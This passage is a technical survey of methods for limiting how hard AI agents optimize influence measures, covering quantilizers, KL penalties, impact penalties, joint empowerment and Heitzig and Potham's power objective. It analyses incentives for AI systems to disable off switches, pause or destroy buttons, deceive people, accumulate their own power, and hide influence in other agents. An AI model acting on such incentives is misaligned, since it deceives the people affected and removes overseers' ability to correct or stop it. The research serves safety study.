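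*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. Carey splits an agent's true performance into the score it receives and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only reduce performance, and it reduces the base's performance by k on average, the quantilizer loses at most k/q. For example, if k is 0.1 and q is 1%, the quantilizer could lose 10, while a copy of the base loses at most 0.1. Selection therefore has to raise the average score by more than 9.9 before the quantilizer has the better guarantee.

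The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do hidden harm worth 100 and another 1% do hidden good worth 100. The base looks harmless because it has no hidden loss on average. But if the score ranks the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% does 100 units of harm every time. Large gains in influence may well be like this, because they can do great good or harm depending on who uses them.

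Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In the first, a hopping robot received points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. In the second, a car received points for being far to the right, not for reaching the finish. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations.

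In all three games, agents that optimized the score directly got high scores but performed badly, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 1%, was substantially better at hopping than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The experiments therefore support limiting the search, but give only weak evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

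The learned quantilizers were approximations, and training an accurate one is difficult. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. That proponent favours AI systems for which each further gain is worth less than the last. The Kelly rule's logarithm of wealth has this property, which discourages gambles. But an agent that uses it still prefers more wealth to less when outcomes are certain, so it would take every unit from v.

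### Soft maximization and KL penalties

Soft maximization favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest. A common way to do this is to penalize an agent for departing from a base policy. If π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base and M is the measure, the agent maximizes

E[M] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(M(a)/β). Suppose two actions are equally likely under the base policy and one scores a point more. When β is 1, the agent takes the higher-scoring action 73% of the time. When β is 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The same happens if β stays at 1 and the gap grows to 10 points, so a soft maximizer almost always takes the higher-scoring action when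 the difference in score is large compared with β.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses a related rule and keeps its parameter finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization. Developers of language models use KL penalties for a similar reason. They train a model to score well with a reward model, which predicts what people will like, and the penalty is meant to keep the trained model's outputs in the range where those predictions are reliable.

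A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, while a KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that increase, so it can allow a rare action to become far more likely. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes each action it keeps 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Another policy with the same divergence could take a one-in-a-billion action about 25% of the time.

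Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly this can fail when errors in the measure have thick tails. Suppose that scores above t occur with probability 1/t³ under the base, and that the very high scores are all errors. A policy could raise the average score by at least 10 points in either of these ways:

| Scores made more common | Probability under the base | New probability | KL divergence |
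|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.22 bits |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 bits |

The larger the errors in the score that a policy exploits, the smaller its penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that with thick-tailed scores, some policy has an average score above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the base policy below any chosen level. If the true value has thin tails, a policy that close to the base cannot have a much higher average true value. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally does something with an extremely high score.

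Satisficing has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that an agent that accepts anything above a threshold ends up no better than the base as the threshold rises. Their proof assumes conditions much like those in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed case.

If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the expected true value without limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1 and noisy for those in between. Under strict selection, nearly all the selected options are mediocre ones with errors that inflate their scores, so their average true value cannot rise much above 1, even though far better options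 exist.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining the rewards that two open reward models gave to random and model-written text. The distributions mostly looked thin-tailed. The team then searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Mixing the highest-reward string into 1% of a language model's answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 nats (19 bits) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So these reward models did not have the flaw that the theorem describes, at least not one that this search could find. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them.

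Influence measures may be more exposed than those reward models. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, because financial returns have thick tails. Capping the reward would make the tails thin, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A designer whose AI gathers wealth must either accept a score that enormous errors can dominate or leave enormous gains and losses out of it.

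Marklund and colleagues' later Goldilocks result, published in 2026, gives some reason for hope because it guarantees that some combination of objective and KL penalty does better than an uninformed policy. This is consistent with the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, because they take a flawed objective as given, while Marklund and colleagues let the designer choose the objective.

### Penalties on the AI's own influence

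Designers could also let an AI pursue its task but penalize it for gaining influence along the way. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there. A penalty on the robot's empowerment might discourage this. But they point out that it might also lead the robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. A robot that can either break the vase or leave it alone has 1 bit of influence over it, and breaking the vase reduces that to zero.

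The robot destroys the vase because the penalty depends on how much influence it has, so any loss of influence counts as an improvement. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner helped to develop, penalizes changes instead. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent maximizes

R(a) − λ × average of |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(wait)|.

R(a) is the reward for the task, Vᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, Vᵢ(wait) is how well it could do so after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Randomly chosen auxiliary goals can work because a large change to the world usually affects how well the agent could pursue many different goals.

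The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and the agent could attain 0.6 of it with the vase intact and 0.5 with the vase broken. In another room, somebody is about to switch the agent off. The agent could attain 0.2 of the goal if it is switched off and 0.6 if it disables the switch. The table compares three penalties with λ = 1.

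| | Breaking the vase | Disabling the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Change in what the agent can attain | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Penalty for having influence, compared with waiting | −0.1 (a reward) | 0.4 |
| Penalty for losses only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Penalty for any change | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Penalizing only losses protects the vase but lets the agent take control of its own off switch. In Turner's tests on small grids, an agent with this penalty did disable the switch. Penalizing gains as well prevented this, but only when the comparison covered several steps of waiting. With a single step, the agent assumed it would disable the switch on the next turn anyway, so disabling it now looked the same as waiting.

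The result also depends on what the agent compares its actions with. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state will resist natural changes and other people's actions. The penalty can instead measure differences from how the world would have been if the agent had never acted. But an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt could then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems in the grid tests. It works badly for an agent driving a car, because doing nothing would mean letting go of the wheel, which is unsafe.

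Attainable utility preservation is poorly suited to a plan to gather influence. In Christiano's proposal, the AI may hold the money for its user, and the method would penalize it for accepting the money and again for spending it. The method better suits an assistant that should increase a person's influence without increasing its own. Even then, it may not protect bystanders, because it measures what the assistant can attain. For example, one of Yang and colleagues' assistants could move any box from a distance. Blocking a bystander's corridor with a box would hardly change what that assistant could do, since it could move the box back at any time.

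Any penalty of this kind also gives an AI a reason to move influence outside what is measured. A company can make its debts look smaller by putting them in a separate firm, and an AI could leave money or computing power with another agent that will do what the AI wants. This would lower the AI's influence score without lowering its effect on the future. Extending the measure to other agents helps only if somebody can tell which of them are acting for the AI.

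### How the limits affect each failure

Most of these limits reduce how strongly an agent maximizes the measure, but they do not correct what the measure counts. In the example with eight buttons, the agent gets 1 bit from watching the lamp and 3 bits from watching a log of its own button presses. A cap of 1 bit leaves it no reason to prefer the log, but if the cap is 2 bits, it can reach the cap only by watching the log.

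If people point cameras at logs one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. But if one pilot in a hundred hovers until the fuel is nearly gone, the same quantilizer may hover every time. It therefore protects people best against failures that are rare in ordinary life, and less well against more common ones, such as hoarding money and ignoring bystanders.

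| Limit | Bystanders and omitted goods | Options that nobody uses | Captured sensors and recounting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the score | Less reason to take more once the agent reaches the cap | Spending below the cap still counts as a loss | Helps only if honest control can reach the cap | Endless effort to be surer |
| Satisficing | Harmful plans can still pass | Spending below the threshold can still fail | A false score can pass | May build a maximizer |
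| Cap with a limit on effort | Rules out the most expensive plans | Little help | Little help, since capturing a sensor can be cheap | Needs a measure of effort |
| Quantilizer | Expected harm at most 1/q times the base's | Helps if hoarding is rare in the base | Helps if such tricks are rare in the base | Harm from many decisions combined |
| KL penalty | Helps if errors are thin-tailed and independent | Helps if the penalty is strong and the base spends | Weak against rare, enormous errors | Thick-tailed errors |
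| Penalty on the AI's empowerment | Less power for the AI, but a reason to destroy things | Does not stop the AI hoarding for its user | Discourages logs of the AI's own actions | Rewards the loss of options |
| Attainable utility preservation | Helps when the harm changes what the AI can attain | May discourage spending | Depends on the auxiliary goals | Influence held through other agents |

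## Mixtures with other people's influence and with other aims

A designer can also put the bystander directly into the objective, which none of these limits does. For example, the designer can train an assistant to maximize joint empowerment, the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. In the earlier example with the rooms, pushing the box raised the user's empowerment from 2 bits to 3 and lowered the bystander's from 2 to 0. The sum falls from 4 bits to 3, so an assistant that maximizes it leaves the box where it is.

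### Adding two people's empowerment together

Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues originally proposed this sum to help cooperating agents coordinate. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used it to try to protect bystanders. Maximizing only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. In those 106, an assistant that maximized the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%.

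Across the 106 layouts, the bystander collected significantly more reward than with the original assistant, and the user significantly less. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, the user still got some help, since both people had more empowerment and more reward than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts some loss to its user may be better aligned with the values of society as a whole, but they leave open whose interests it should serve. The layouts were very similar, so the loss to users in other settings could be much larger or smaller.

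Maximizing the sum protects the bystander only if the user would gain less than the bystander would lose. If pushing the box let the user reach 64 rooms, the user would have 6 bits. The sum would rise from 4 bits to 6, so the assistant would shut the bystander in. A sum also ranks one person with 10 bits and another with none above two people with 1 bit each, because the totals are 10 bits and 2.

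A sum doesn't always favour concentration. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers of options, and for a fixed total the product is largest when the numbers are equal. If an AI has 16 options to divide between two people, giving each of them 8 yields 6 bits, while a split of 15 and 1 yields only 3.9. Concentration becomes attractive when bits are easier to add for one person than for another. If a dollar buys 1.1 bits for a healthy, well-educated person and 1 bit for someone who is ill, an AI with $10 to spend maximizes the sum by giving all of it to the first person.

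### A total that protects people with few options

Heitzig and Potham designed their 2025 objective to discourage this kind of trade. It starts from their measure of a person's power, which with the suggested exponent of 2 is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g. The AI estimates this probability from a model in which people act partly from habit, including social norms, and partly by imperfect planning.

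The modelled person also expects the AI to take the worst action that it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham assume this to give the AI a reason to make binding promises, such as labelling a button and committing to do what the label says. A promise rules out some bad actions, so the modelled person can plan better and attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that real people are this distrustful.

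The exponent gives the AI a reason to make outcomes more reliable. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

The objective then combines the power of everyone on the AI's list:

U = −(Σ 2^(−W))^η,

where the sum is over people and η is slightly above 1. For a single moment, η does not affect which situation ranks higher, so it can be ignored for now. Since 2^W is the effective number of goals a person can attain, each person contributes minus one divided by that number.

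| First person | Second person | Plain sum | −Σ 2^(−W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | −1 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 | −1.001 |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 11 | −0.501 |
| 5 bits | 5 bits | 10 | −0.063 |

Someone with no choice at all contributes −1, and the other person's contribution never rises above zero, however much power they have. The total for the second row therefore can't reach −1, even if the first person becomes all-powerful. If the person who gains already had at least 1 bit, no gain can make up for the loss of the other person's last binary choice. If the person who gains had none, the total would start at −1.5, and giving them 10 bits by taking the other person's last choice would raise it to −1.001.

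People with many options get much less protection. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when someone with many options loses one, two extra options for someone equally well off make up for it, as do five for someone with twice as many options. For example, the AI would take one option from a person who has 100 to give five to a person who has 200.

Protection of the last binary choice also weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have 1 bit each, the total is −1.5. Taking the last choice from one of them and giving the other two 10 bits each raises it to −1.002. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this, using a parameter ξ that multiplies W in the exponent. One person's last bit is safe from gains to k others, all starting with 1 bit, if

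k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 paper, this protects one person against the gains of one other. Protecting one person against the gains of 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power. It would halve everyone else's options, from 16 to 8, to raise one person from 2 options to 2.1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But no value of ξ both protects each person's last choice in a large population and allows ordinary compromises among the rest.

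The objective does not rule out concentrating influence either. Suppose two people share one unit of resources, and each person's influence grows with the square of their resources. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, for a total score of −1.68. Giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other 0 bits, for a total score of −1.5, so the AI chooses the unequal division. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI prefers an equal split when influence grows in proportion to resources or more slowly.

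The AI sums U over time, discounting later periods, and η affects how it divides power between periods. Suppose one plan gives two people 1 bit and 2 bits of power this year and swaps them next year, while a second plan gives both people 1 bit this year and 2 bits next year. Without discounting, the plans tie when η = 1. When η = 1.1, the first plan scores slightly higher (−1.457 versus −1.467) because it spreads the group's power more evenly over time.

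### A test with one person

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 objective in a small grid world with a robot and one simulated human. A locked door stood between the human and the cell they wanted to reach. Only the robot could pick up the key and open the door. The robot had no information about which cell the human wanted, so it counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside.

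This shows that the objective can produce useful help without any information about the person's goal. But the test had only one person, so it doesn't show how the AI would divide power between people, which is the most distinctive part of the proposal. Simpler measures can also produce this kind of help. In *AvE*, the assistant freed trapped people by maximizing their empowerment. The 2026 paper adds axioms and proofs but no new experiment, and it leaves methods for larger worlds to a later paper.

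### Menus, confirmations and delay

Heitzig and Potham also analyse several small examples on paper, including one about how many options an AI should offer. An AI that maximizes empowerment adds as many as it can, but people make more mistakes when they have more options. Suppose someone's probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^β for the one they want and to 1 for each of the others. With an exponent of 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or 19 when β is 3.

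However, a person choosing from a menu of 19 options would pick the one they want only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for a menu of five. The objective still scores the longer menu higher, at 2.40 bits compared with 1.80, because the extra goals outweigh the extra mistakes. Many people would rather have the shorter menu. A higher exponent would shorten the menu, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give reliability.

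In another example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B but mistakenly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI commits itself to act once the person has given an order and confirmed it a certain number of times. If the answers don't all agree, they start again. Each answer takes one time step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of attaining the goal by 0.99. The table shows the discounted probability that the person gets what they want.

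| Confirmations after the order | 2025 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| One | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.988 | 0.958 |

The AI asks for two confirmations under the 2025 formula and one under the 2026 formula. The numbers differ because the 2025 formula leaves out the delay during the first round of questions. Some checking helps under both formulas, but an AI that maximizes empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

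The AI asks for more confirmations when the modelled person is more patient, though the number grows slowly. If each step multiplied the value by 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the best number of confirmations under the 2026 formula would rise from one to three. Both calculations assume that the AI cares only about the person's present power. Heitzig and Potham note in the 2025 paper that an AI that also cares about later power will ask even more often, because the person keeps the choice for as long as the AI delays. This delay is a milder form of the behavior of the copilot that would not land. In the example, a binding commitment makes the AI obey after the last confirmation, so a designer who relies on this result needs a way to make such commitments binding.

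### Incentives that designers may not want

The objective can give an AI a reason to deceive people. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

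Each person does better by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. An AI that can influence their expectations therefore gets the best result by convincing each of them that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. Ignoring η, the total is then about −3.6, compared with −10 when both have correct beliefs and only one cooperates. The two people together do better only because the AI has misled them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for differences between what people expect of each other and what they will really do. This would reduce the incentive to deceive, but designers would have to choose another weight.

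The AI also has a reason to protect itself, because people lose its help when they switch it off. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help, and a working pause button and a working destroy button each add one goal. If the AI expects a 1% chance per step that the person will use each button, it leaves the pause button working in nearly all cases but always disables the destroy button, because destruction is permanent. If the chance for the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the AI leaves that button working too, but only if the person could attain at least 92 goals without its help.

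The AI may also disable its pause button. In the 2026 analysis, it does so roughly when the probability of a pause, multiplied by the number of goals the person would lose during the pause, exceeds the one goal that the button adds. The more people depend on the AI, the stronger its reason to prevent them from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI should plan as if, with some small probability at each step, it might break down or start working against people's power. This would discourage it from making people too dependent on it.

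The AI's own power can grow as well. Imagine a robot that opens a series of boxes full of switches, fewer than half of which have labels that humans can read. The robot gives the person the switches with readable labels, keeps the rest and moves on to the next box, because explaining the rest is impossible and handing them over would take time. It soon controls more switches than the person does. Similarly, an AI that does research could gain power by publishing findings that only other AI systems can use. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also rises. It is a problem under Christiano's argument, which concerns the share of influence people hold, because that share falls in this example.

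Finally, the AI may withhold dangerous options. If someone can attain 100 goals and asks for a pill that would put them in a permanent coma, the AI provides it only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to this, but the same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice that leaves a person with much less power, including some that people make for good reasons.

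### Combining influence with a task

Most AI systems have a task, and a designer can add a term for influence to the task reward. *AvE* gave this term a small weight in a copilot's reward, and the copilot landed more often. A large weight made it hover. But when the weight is small, enough task reward can outweigh any loss of influence.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper suggests using power as a constraint instead. The AI pursues its current user's task, but may take only actions expected to keep people's long-term power at or above its present level. No amount of task reward can justify violating the constraint. However, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such constraints may be impossible to meet. For example, a craft with limited fuel can reach fewer positions over time whether it hovers or lands, so a copilot that measures power only by reachable positions would have no permitted action.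 The constraint also applies to people's total power, so with ξ = 1 the AI could still take away one person's last choice if two others gained enough.

Another possibility they mention is to let the AI learn what a person wants and give the likelier goals more weight. This deals with the hovering more directly. Suppose the pilot can reach 16 landing sites, and the AI believes with probability w that the pilot wants site 7. If the AI uses its probabilities as the weights, landing there on the last of the fuel reduces the pilot's power by log₂(1/w) bits. The loss is 4 bits when the AI has no idea which site the pilot wants, 1 bit when w is 50% and 0.15 bits when w is 90%. The AI therefore becomes more willing to use up the pilot's options as it learns which site the pilot wants.

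The improvement depends on the AI being right about the pilot's goal. If it is 90% sure the pilot wants site 7 but the pilot wants site 12, it will give almost no weight to losing site 12. Designers could limit how quickly the AI becomes confident, or have it gradually forget what it has learned in case the pilot's goals change. Heitzig and Potham see a range of designs, from an AI that only empowers people to an ordinary assistant.

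### Penalties on other agents' power

Instead of rewarding influence, a designer can penalize dependence. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to do a task without giving any teammate too much power over the others. They define agent j's power over agent i as the most that j could reduce i's expected reward by changing its action for one step. Each agent then maximizes

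task reward − λ × (power that others have over it).

In the simplest example, each of two players chooses X, Y or Z. Choosing X normally earns a player 3 points, but the other player can reduce this to 0 by choosing Z. Choosing Y always earns 2. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so a player prefers Y, the safe action, when λ is above 1/3.

The penalty has to apply in every situation, including ones that should never arise. If it applied only at the start, the agents would guard against a first failure but not a second, because the calculation allows for only one. They would therefore trust a teammate more after it had failed.

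Li and Dennis tested the idea in a cooking game based on Overcooked. One agent can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each agent has a private pot some distance away and a shared pot nearby. The team makes 9 soups if one agent uses the shared pot and 8 if both use their private ones. But an agent can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient, which nobody can take out. In a second version, the wrong ingredient causes an explosion that carries a penalty of 100,000 points.

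They compared ordinary training with two other methods. One occasionally replaces a teammate's action with a harmful one during training. The other subtracts the power penalty at every step. The table gives averages over five runs, with power summed over each game.

| Game | Training | Task reward | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled soup (λ = 0.25) | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
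| | Occasional harmful actions | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| | Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosion (λ = 0.0001) | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| | Occasional harmful actions | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| | Penalty at every step | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The penalty worked in both games but reduced the task reward by about 10%, a loss well worth accepting in the explosion game. Occasional harmful actions worked in the first game but not in the second, where one action in 10,000 was too rare for the agents to learn from reliably. Applying the penalty at every step avoids this problem, but calculating it requires trying alternative actions in a simulator that can be reset, which is easy for a cooking game and much harder for a company or a city.

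The results are good evidence that teams can protect themselves against a single failure without giving up much reward. They are weaker evidence about agents with conflicting interests, because both cooks received the same reward. The formula protects the agent that uses it. If an AI had its own reward, people who could switch it off would have power over it, and the penalty would give it a reason to remove their off switch. To protect people, the penalty would have to apply to the AI's power over them, and calculating that power requires an estimate of the people's reward.

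Two features of the measure could hide serious risks. It considers only one bad action at a time, so an agent that needs two steps to do any harm may appear to have no power. For teams of more than two, Li and Dennis average the power of the other members and leave the best way to combine these values to future work. In an average, one teammate who can destroy 100 points and nine who can destroy nothing count the same as ten who can each destroy 10. The penalty therefore discourages dependence on the group, but not concentrating the power to do harm in one member.

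### Weights, people and models

Every mixture needs weights. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight but point out that no ground truth determines whom an assistant should favour. Heitzig and Potham's ξ similarly determines how much other people must gain to justify a loss to someone with few options. When the mixture includes a task, designers also need an exchange rate between bits and reward. Li and Dennis avoid this by measuring power in the same units as the reward. Their λ corresponds to how likely a teammate is to turn harmful, which designers can at least try to estimate from experience.

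An objective that covers several people also needs a list of who counts, and the list creates further incentives. In a plain sum, every additional person with some options adds bits, so an AI that could affect the size of the population would gain by increasing it. In Heitzig and Potham's total, every additional person contributes a negative number, so the AI would gain from a smaller population. Under this total, three people with 1 bit each score −1.5. If one dies and the AI removes them from the list, the total rises to −1. If they stay on the list with 0 bits, it falls to −2. Keeping the dead on the list removes the incentive to let people die, but the AI would still have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when an AI's decisions affect very large groups.

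The AI also needs a model of each person on the list. Even a plain sum requires it to know what actions every bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. Heitzig and Potham's objective also depends on predictions of how people would pursue their goals. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to wishful thinking about what people can do.

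Such errors affect how the AI divides its help. Suppose that someone who uses a wheelchair can attain 2 goals in a building, but the AI treats everyone as able to climb stairs and credits this person with 8. Their contribution to the total is then −1/8 instead of −1/2, and the AI values a small increase in their power only a quarter as much as it should. It would focus on helping people who appear to have fewer options, and the error would not show up in its own score.

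## Whether limits and mixtures make the measure neutral

Caps, quantilizers and joint empowerment can all reduce the harm caused when an agent maximizes an influence measure hard. But the repaired measure can still favour some goals or some people. If it does, an AI that uses it decides some things that people meant to decide later, even if it causes little damage.

### The choice inside each repair

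No repair works until somebody has picked a number, a list or a standard of comparison.

| Repair | What somebody has to choose first | What the choice tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or satisficing threshold | The level at which more influence stops counting | Goals that cost less than that level |
| Quantilizer or KL penalty | The base distribution and the strength of the limit | Goals that people in the base already pursue |
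| Attainable utility preservation | The auxiliary goals and the reference policy | People who are content with what happens if the AI does nothing |
| Longer horizon | The cutoff date or discount rate | Patient people, and saving over spending |
| Measuring selected parts of the world | Which differences count | Goals that concern those parts |
| Joint empowerment | Whose empowerment to add, and with what weights | People on the list, especially those whose options are cheap to increase |
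| Heitzig and Potham's total | The lists of goals and people, and the parameter ξ | People with few options, and goals that the list divides finely |
| Learned weights on goals | The AI's starting beliefs and how fast it learns | Goals that the AI already considers likely |

Suppose one person wants a $50,000 boat and another wants to found a $50 million hospital, and each has an AI that stops earning at $1 million. That pays for the boat but only 2% of the hospital. Neither person's score changes if they swap goals, so a test that only swaps labels does not detect this difference.

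A quantilizer favours customary actions, because the bound that protects people from rare harms also applies to rare good deeds. If lenders in the base distribution fund a certain kind of project once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% funds it at most once in 1,000, however much influence the project would bring.

Joint empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's total both satisfy anonymity, but only among the people on the list. If closing a footpath gives the user and a neighbour one more bit of empowerment each, an assistant that maximizes the sum of their empowerment closes it, even if a third person relied on the path. Heitzig and Potham's formula for one person's power ends by taking a logarithm, a step they call "somewhat arbitrary" in their 2025 paper. This step doesn't change which situation the AI ranks best for one person, but it can change how the AI trades one person's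 power against another's.

Neutrality between descriptions is the hardest test to pass. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that Heitzig and Potham's measure can be expressed in terms of probability. If a goal is drawn from a list of N equally likely goals, and p is the probability that the person achieves it, with a deduction for unreliable success, then the person's power is log₂ N + log₂ p. Treating all listed goals alike therefore amounts to assuming that each is equally likely, and what that assumption implies depends on how the goals are listed.

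For example, suppose an AI must close off one of two careers for somebody who could become a nurse or a farmer. If the list contains just those two goals, p is 1/2 either way, each career is worth 0 bits and the AI is indifferent. Now suppose somebody replaces "nurse" with four entries, one for each local hospital where a nurse could choose to work. Nursing then has p = 4/5 and is worth 2 bits, while farming has p = 1/5 and is still worth 0, so the AI protects nursing. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires that adding an unreachable goal not change the score, but it doesn't prevent this kind of padding because all four hospitals are reachable. Giving the hospitals a combined weight of one half would restore the tie, but whoever chose that weight would be deciding that nursing and farming matter equally.

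### Why no measure of power ranks every choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a result that gives some reason to doubt that a better formula would avoid such decisions. Tarsney asks whether power is a convergent means, something that agents with most goals have reason to pursue.

Tarsney's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Each position in the tree gives it access to a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution need not be uniform, but it must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of utilities and give zero probability to complete indifference.

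On this approach, having more power means being able to bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and works out how a random agent would choose between two positions, X and Y.

| Kind of power | X gives more than Y if | The random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | More likely to choose X (strict convergence) |
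| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose X (absolute convergence) |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose X (weak convergence) |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose X (strict convergence) |

Staying alive usually gives an agent more power by inclusion, because a living agent can do nothing and get much the same result as a dead one. Having money may come close to satisfying interiority if money helps with every goal. But most real choices close off something, so neither definition applies very often. The permuted versions apply more widely because they ignore which outcomes an agent can reach, but this can also make them misleading.

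Suppose plan A sells a family's farm and pays for a house in either of two cities, while plan B keeps the farm. If the farm is relabelled as one of the cities, plan A offers everything plan B does, plus one more option. Plan A has 1 bit of empowerment and plan B has 0, and their POWER is 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the family's favourite, plan A includes the favourite two thirds of the time. In the other third of cases, the family prefers the farm, so plan A gives them more power but leaves them worse off.

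All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of all positions guarantees that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. The proof compares two positions in a case with four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

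| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A population can treat the four outcomes alike whether almost all its agents are easy to please or almost all are hard to please, so symmetry between outcomes can't determine which position gives more power. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average of the best attainable expected utility, which is the idea behind POWER, is 0.6 for both positions. This tie results from the uniform distribution and doesn't describe either kind of agent.

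A measure can thus pass the label-swapping test and still favour some kinds of preferences over others. Someone who would be happy in most towns mainly wants to avoid the bad one. A violinist who cares about a single orchestra will accept a higher risk of ending up somewhere dreary for a better chance of joining it. When these two people prefer different options, any complete measure must either rank the options as one of them does or rank them equally, which matches neither person's preference.

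The disagreement shrinks near absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than absolute power, and coming close to it is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

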